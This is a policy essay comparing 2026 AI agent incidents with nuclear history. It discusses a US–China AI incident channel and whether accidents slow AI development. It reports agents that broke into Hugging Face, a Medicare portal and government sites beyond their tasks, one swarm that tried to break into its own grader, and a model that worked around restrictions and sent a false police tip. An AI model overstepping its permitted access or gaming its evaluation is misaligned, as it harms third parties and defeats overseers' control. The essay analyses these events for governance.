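Public alarm about the ship cannot explain the dialogue, because the dialogue was planned before CNN's story. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and the news site Domino Theory was writing about plans for talks in mid-September before the story appeared. The mistake happened that spring, so American officials may have known about it when the presidents met in May, but there is no evidence that it influenced them.

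The incidents are a better explanation for the emergency channel. The Chinese statement in May mentioned only a dialogue. By September Bessent also wanted an emergency line, which he connected with dangers such as agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). By then, the agents' break-ins had given officials a concrete reason to want such a line. CNN's story may have made the proposal harder to refuse.

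As with the 1963 hotline, the idea came before the alarm, since Ruhl had proposed an incidents hotline in 2024. Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes unofficial talks in which American and Chinese experts had also practised for incidents. They compared what each side meant by "loss of control" and worked through scenarios about non-state groups and about AI systems that behave inconsistently. This sequence fits Kingdon's model well, and Yuyuan Tantian even wrote that a policy window had opened. Without the incidents, the two governments would probably still have talked about AI, but they might not have agreed on a channel.

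### Telling an accident from an attack

The main argument for the channel is that the victim of an AI accident may be unable to tell it from an attack. The Center for International Security and Strategy, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that great powers that already distrust each other could easily mistake an incident involving AI and computer networks for deliberate escalation.

Suppose an American company's AI agent, trying to finish an unrelated task, breaks into a Chinese power company's network. The Chinese engineers see an intruder that comes from American servers, finds weak points and copies passwords. A military hacker preparing to cut off the power would do the same things. Investigators can often work out where an intruder came from, but they can tell much less about what anyone intended. The choice of target is a less useful clue with an agent than with a human hacker,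 because an agent may enter a power company's network for reasons its own developer cannot explain.

The Chinese government could ask Washington whether it had ordered an attack, but Washington would deny it either way. Washington might also know nothing about the agent, because the company might not have noticed what its agent was doing or might not have told anyone.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a channel could help. Suppose that 90 of 100 such intrusions are accidents, 10 are attacks, and the victim can't tell them apart. In 60% of the accidents, the other government learns of the intrusion in time and sends a warning within a day. In 20% of the attacks, it sends a false warning to gain time.

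| What the victim sees | Accidents | Attacks | Chance that it is an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An intrusion, with no channel in place | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| An intrusion and a warning | 54 | 2 | 4% |
| An intrusion and no warning | 36 | 8 | 18% |

A warning cuts the chance that an incident was an attack by more than half, but silence nearly doubles it, because the victim now expects to hear about accidents. A channel can therefore make some accidents more dangerous if companies are slow to tell their own governments about them. If the government learned of only 20% of accidents in time, a warning would be as likely after an attack as after an accident, so the chance of an attack would stay at 10%.

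A government could make its warnings more believable by including information that would ruin a deliberate attack, such as the passwords the agent has stolen and how to shut it out. Those details might also reveal what the company's best models can do. This is the same trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described for weapons inspections.

The channel would have done little in the case of the ship. Until the final review, nobody in the US military knew that AI had made a mistake, so nobody would have thought to report an AI incident. The Americans could have asked China what was on board, but they would hardly have trusted the answer. The channel could have helped if the troops had boarded, because the United States could then have explained the mistake before China decided how to respond.

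### How 2026 compares with 1963

Kennedy and Khrushchev had both spent days expecting war, but there is no sign that Trump or Xi had a similar experience over AI. The danger from the ship had passed months before the public heard of it, and even American commanders seem to have been frightened only in retrospect. Under Michael Cohen's theory of nuclear learning, only fear of imminent war makes leaders more cautious, so these incidents should change little. A channel with no agreed limits roughly fits that prediction.

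In 1962 both leaders also knew who was responsible, and American photographs showed the Soviet missiles. The leaders could settle the crisis between themselves because they commanded the weapons, although their control was imperfect, as the Soviet submarines showed.

Far more people control AI than control nuclear weapons, and a channel between Washington and Beijing can do little about people whom neither government controls. Private companies run the most capable systems, and anyone can download some of the others. Bessent complained after Shenzhen about "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. If a criminal in a third country uses such a model to attack an American hospital, Beijing may know less about it than Washington does. The Center for International Security and Strategy worries that AI will give small groups or individuals biological capabilities that once required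 a state laboratory.

Like the hotline, the channel itself needs no verification. Limits on AI would be harder to check than the test ban. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but a dangerous training run happens inside a data centre that looks much like any other. The Shenzhen agreement on military AI is also hard to verify. To confirm that a person approves each Chinese strike, American inspectors would have to watch China's command systems at work, which no army would allow.

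The leaders also differ in what they want. Kennedy had pursued a test ban for years, whereas Trump, according to Berkowitz, has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. For weeks before the September summit, prominent people in technology and politics had called for stricter rules, and some wanted companies to slow down. Trump agreed to the channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, his administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent argues that staying ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

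A country that wants to win can still accept some limits. Kennedy also wanted to stay ahead, and McNamara supported a partial test ban partly because he expected it to preserve an American advantage. But a limit that preserves an American lead in AI gives China a reason to refuse it. The two countries' best chatbots were close in early 2026. According to figures in Huxiu, people comparing answers from the leading American and Chinese models preferred the American one only about 55% of the time. China is further behind in making chips. A pause in developing new models might therefore look fair to both sides, while a freeze on computing power would not.

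China and the United States may also want somewhat different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the previous official AI dialogue, in 2024, mostly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had done with earlier climate talks. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk.

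That difference could matter in an emergency, because a country that values a channel as a sign of good relations may stop using it when relations turn bad. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Washington and Moscow, by contrast, used their hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, while backing opposite sides.

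### The case against nuclear analogies

Some critics think that comparing AI with nuclear weapons misleads governments from the start. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, from anywhere, and that the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons finds the comparison useful here because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much power.

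The analogy then fails because a nuclear weapon does its damage as soon as someone uses it, while a released model does harm later, when other people use it for purposes such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Gibbons quotes two experts in Foreign Affairs, who say that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve.

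This is a strong objection to copying nuclear arms control. Treaties between the superpowers worked by limiting objects that the two governments owned, such as missiles in silos. A similar treaty on AI would have to control companies, and would come too late for any model that people had already downloaded. The objection also suggests that a hotline between the two presidents may not reach the people who matter most, because the most useful person to call if an agent gets loose is probably an engineer at the company that built it.

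Gibbons also criticises people who use the nuclear comparison to argue for a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to develop advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The nuclear analogy can therefore be used to argue for building the technology first, as the United States did in the 1940s, or for talking to the rival, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Gibbons rejects the race but wants to give the government time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

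Supporters of the channel can accept most of this criticism. The hotline was useful because two rivals could misunderstand each other, and American and Chinese officials could misunderstand an AI incident whether or not AI resembles nuclear weapons.

A channel also needs less trust than a treaty. A country that signs a treaty limiting AI could fall behind if the other side cheats, but a country that joins a channel gives up no models or chips and can ignore messages it does not believe. Xiao (2026), deputy director of the Tsinghua center, argues for this kind of practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao points out that the two governments had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024, despite a growing number of incidents. Bessent made a similar case for the Shenzhen agreement, saying that keeping people involved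 in military decisions had nothing to do with competition.

The channel will need some trust to be useful. A government that reports an accident admits that one of its companies lost control of a system, and it may worry that the other side will use the admission as propaganda or as a reason for sanctions. According to Huxiu, China insists that the two sides decide together what counts as a serious threat, so that Washington cannot set the threshold alone. Reporting a few minor incidents first would carry little risk and would let each government see how the other handled the information.

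## Would an AI accident slow AI development within a country?

By early December 2026, a series of incidents involving AI agents had not slowed AI development in the United States. Developers promised more outside checks and changed how they run some tests, but Congress passed no law in response. The incidents did very little damage, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Three Mile Island also did almost no physical harm, and the NRC still issued no operating licences for ten months afterwards.

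### The incidents and how people learned of them

By late July 2026 the public knew that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI then disclosed that the agents had entered four more services during the same incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, and he calls the economic damage minimal.

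On 24 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had also broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held totals on health spending, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The agent opened both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Albanese said nobody believed "at this stage" that it had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

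Albanese dated the break-in to 18 July, while Coker puts it in June. Either way, Australians heard about it more than two months later. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too.

Amodei admits that similar but less severe incidents happened at Anthropic. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July one Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it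 "unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

People heard about most of these events only after the danger had passed, but during the Three Mile Island accident, families near the plant had to decide whether to leave while engineers were still trying to cool the reactor. Radiation sensors in Sweden revealed the Chernobyl accident while the Soviet government was hiding it. Outsiders have no comparable instrument for detecting AI accidents. The owner of a hacked server may notice an intruder without knowing that it was an AI agent, so the public depends heavily on disclosures by the companies that new rules would restrict.

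### Restrictions that came before the alarm

The American government took its most forceful AI action of 2026 before the public knew about any of this. President Trump had begun his term by ordering officials to end the previous administration's AI rules, and in his 2025 plan he described AI as a race for "global dominance" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). But by early May 2026, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

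The situation changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In June Trump signed an executive order on AI. The same month his administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced their removal from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In early August officials reportedly finished a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models, but did not publish it.

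So the government imposed its strictest limit because of what a model could do, before any accident had become public. Tetlock's sceptics predicted that an alarming test result would change their minds more than a disaster would, and the government's response fits that prediction. It also shows that an American administration can restrict a model quickly when it wants to.

The state laws also originated separately from the incidents, so they aren't evidence that the incidents produced restraint. California's law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, but legislators passed it well before the incidents. In July 2026, at about the time of the Hugging Face disclosures, Illinois's governor signed a law that will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but the legislature had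 to write and pass the bill first.

### Calls to slow down

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter appeared in the same week as new details about Hugging Face, but the timing alone doesn't show that the break-ins prompted it, and the letter was mainly about the danger of automated AI development.

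In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer. He thinks a swarm with the same faults but more ability could cause catastrophic damage, and worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. That timeline is a guess, as he offers no calculation to support it. But his reasoning is sound in one respect, since an agent's harmless failure can reveal a fault that would be dangerous in a stronger agent.

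Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that someone independent can check their safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

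He also answers the fair objection that a slowdown is useless unless someone uses the time. In 2023, when campaigners first asked for a pause, he thought researchers had little to study because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Current models fail in ways worth investigating, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call, but Trump rejected it within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also described the warnings as exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Congress was no more eager, and *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) describes the industry's warnings as running into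 "political intransigence". In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged that major safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

### The White House accord

Trump responded to the incidents with a one-page agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. The companies also promised to work to stop their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, clearly referring to the summer's events. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs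 sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

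The accord resembles INPO, the policing body that American utilities set up after Three Mile Island, but INPO had the backing of a regulator that could close plants. No one has announced a penalty for an AI company that breaks the accord, although the text allows for future "laws or regulations".

Critics attacked Amodei's position from opposite sides. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the industry to police itself, especially under the leading company's direction. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks later dismissed Amodei's proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

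Some of what Amodei writes supports his critics. He says coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up "commercial advantage". A slowdown that binds everyone would also tend to keep Anthropic ahead. But a company can profit from a rule that is also needed, as DuPont expected to profit from the Montreal Protocol. Karpf's objection is easier to answer than Sacks's, because a government could adopt the limits and choose the evaluators itself.

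### What had happened by December

In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which turned the proposal into an outline for a law. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone less confident of that would want a longer wait than 60 to 90 days.

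*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's appeal got a cold reception outside Anthropic. But VandeHei and Allen describe OpenAI and Google DeepMind joining Anthropic on the same day in asking for strict limits. The cold reception came largely from politicians, who were already tired of AI executives. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see these executives as a political liability.

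| Stage | Response to the incidents in the United States, by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Demanded | A federal law with audits and speed limits; coordination between companies and between countries |
| Promised | Outside auditors, board oversight and better controls under the White House accord; possibly a ten-person safety board |
| Enacted | No federal law |
| Carried out | Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and suspended live internet access for its internal tests; OpenAI postponed its stock market listing |

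None of the measures in the last row limits how fast a company trains new models. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched products designed to let AI work more independently, and The New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the break-ins. Anthropic's suspension is the closest parallel to the American decision to ground nuclear-armed bombers after the 1968 crash, because in both cases the organisation responsible stopped one dangerous practice and kept the larger programme.

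In Kingdon's terms, the United States now has a recognised problem and a detailed proposal, but not the political conditions to act on them. That could change when the Congress elected in November meets. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, said that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Australia may act first. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government was planning a crackdown on AI after the Medicare breach.

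### Whether public opinion moved

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September 2026, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. These figures cannot show that the incidents changed anyone's mind, because Americans were already wary. In July 2023, a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down. The two polls asked different questions, so the lower figure in 2026 does not mean that support had fallen.

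The September poll also came a few days after the heads of the leading companies asked for a slowdown, and before Albanese revealed the Medicare breach. Some respondents may have been reacting to the executives more than to the agents. A pollster would have had to ask the same question before July and again afterwards to separate these effects.

Public support for a slowdown may also create little political pressure for one, because people who tell pollsters that slower development would be better may still vote on other issues, such as the price of electricity.

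### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted directly on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Voters in ten states approved 40 of 41 local ballot measures that restricted data centre construction in various ways, according to Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*.

Local opposition to data centres is the closest parallel so far to local opposition to reactors. Data centres and power stations are both large buildings fixed in one place, and they impose burdens on their neighbours that distant customers don't share. But the reported reasons for opposing data centres have little to do with rogue agents. Betz lists energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger about utility costs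 and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisers had been waging for years.

In Texas the argument was mostly about public money. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the state's sales tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost $3.3 billion. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wants to end it. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the state giving billions to data centres while telling them there was no money for schools. During the campaign, Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions.

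These accounts come from reporters and campaigners, not from surveys of why people voted as they did. Some voters may have been thinking about AI as well as their bills. The 41 places were also not typical, since a measure reaches the ballot where somebody already objects strongly enough to put it there. But the opposition had been growing for at least a year, so the summer's incidents can't have started it.

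How people react to the companies' response will give a better idea of what they object to. Trump predicted that developers would make communities "happy" with "massive contributions". If residents mainly dislike higher bills and lost tax revenue, a company can probably win some of them over by paying for its own power and giving up its tax break. Money would do much less to reassure residents who feared the models themselves.

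Refusals of permission played only a small part in the American reactor halt. A developer turned away by one town can usually try another, since a data centre can serve customers far away. Forty local defeats will therefore raise costs and cause delays more than they will stop AI development. A moratorium across Texas would be a bigger obstacle. Even then, blocking new data centres would not make existing models safer, and an agent running in an older data centre could still cause an accident.

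The votes could matter more after a bad AI accident, because opponents of data centres could use the accident as British miners' unions used Chernobyl. These opponents now have experienced local groups and a record of winning. A frightening accident would give them a national argument, and would give people worried about AI a network of people who know how to block a project.

### AI companies are stronger than the utilities were

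Three Mile Island hit an industry that had already nearly stopped ordering reactors. AI companies were in the opposite position in September 2026. Anthropic had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was planning a stock market listing that it hoped would value it at more than $2 trillion. In its draft prospectus, the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, two months after the Hugging Face disclosures.

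This is probably the main reason to expect an accident to have less effect on AI than on nuclear power, but it could stop being true. If AI revenue disappointed investors and companies were already cancelling data centres, an accident might end projects that were struggling anyway, and people might later blame the accident for the whole decline.

Political money also makes a slowdown less likely. After Chernobyl, fossil-fuel firms stood to gain from restricting nuclear power, but no comparable industry would take over AI's customers if AI stopped. People who run or finance AI companies also gave heavily to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million in 2025, according to The Straits Times.

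Foreign competition is another difference. An American utility that cancelled a reactor lost no customers to a Soviet one. AI developers sell across borders and some are close behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model, made in China, was about three months behind the best public models from companies that keep theirs private. If one country stopped and everyone else continued at the same speed:

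remaining lead = present lead − length of the halt

A two-month halt would leave a lead of about one month. After a six-month halt, the country that stopped would be three months behind.

This calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, and Epoch AI, a research group, puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Followers would also slow down if they had been learning from the leader's products. Still, Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the whole lead on Raschka's estimate. Developers could do other work during the wait, so they would not lose all of that time, but the comparison shows why he also wants agreements with other countries. The US–China channel for AI incidents does not commit either country to slowing down.

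### Whether a halt would be harder to start

The president opposes a slowdown, Congress has not acted, and no American agency has a routine power over AI like the NRC's power to license reactors. In 1979 the NRC could hold up new plants by withholding licenses. A government that wants to stop AI training usually has to take some new action, which the companies can challenge in court.

Software is also harder to stop than a power station. An inspector can see whether a reactor is running, but anyone with enough computers can run a copy of a downloadable model, and no order to an American company would recall those copies.

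There is also a good case that an accident would slow AI development. Training the most capable models takes large data centres and expensive chips, which a government can find and regulate. The White House accord needed only six companies, whereas dozens of utilities were building reactors. The export controls of June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models out of public use within about two months of the Mythos announcement, without an accident or a new law.

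The heads of several leading AI companies have also asked for something close to an industry-wide slowdown, which utilities did not ask of the NRC. Each company has reason to fear stopping alone, so these requests could make a general limit easier to adopt than the 2026 record suggests. The companies' support may weaken when a bill would delay one of their own products.

An accident like those of 2026 seems unlikely to lead to a halt in AI development. A halt would be much more likely if an accident killed people, outside investigators could trace it to an AI system, and the public followed it as it happened. Even then, the first limits would probably apply to the kind of system involved, such as agents with access to hospital equipment or the open internet. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, governments mostly let working reactors keep running while they changed the rules.

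### Whether a halt would be easier to reverse

AI companies could restart faster than the nuclear industry because their chips and most of their engineers would still be available after a halt. As a small example, Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model to the public by November, after the June restrictions. The restrictions affected one company for a few months, so they are weak evidence about a halt lasting years.

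Some limits on AI would even loosen by themselves. Suppose that a law forbids training runs above a certain amount of computing, and that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. After three years, a run at the legal limit would achieve what once took:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the limit

The regulatory ratchet would work poorly on a fixed computing limit, because regulators would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its original size just to keep the rule as strict as it was. A rule that requires thicker concrete around a reactor, by contrast, stays equally strict without being updated. The ratchet would work better on a rule that makes developers prove a model safe before release, because officials could keep asking for more proof.

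Foreign competition would also create pressure to resume development. A company overtaken by a Chinese competitor would lobby hard to start again, and national security officials would support it. The American nuclear industry had few such allies until AI companies began to need its electricity.

Data centres would recover more slowly than other parts of AI because, like reactors, they need land, a building and a connection to the grid. If towns and states blocked new sites for several years, developers couldn't make up the lost capacity in a month, even after opinion changed. Builders and equipment suppliers might also have moved on to other customers, as they did when utilities stopped ordering reactors.

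A halt after a large number of deaths could also last because people came to associate AI with those deaths. Italy has not reopened a reactor in the decades since Chernobyl. It could have bought designs, equipment and expertise from France, but for most of that time it lacked a government willing to ask voters to accept reactors again.
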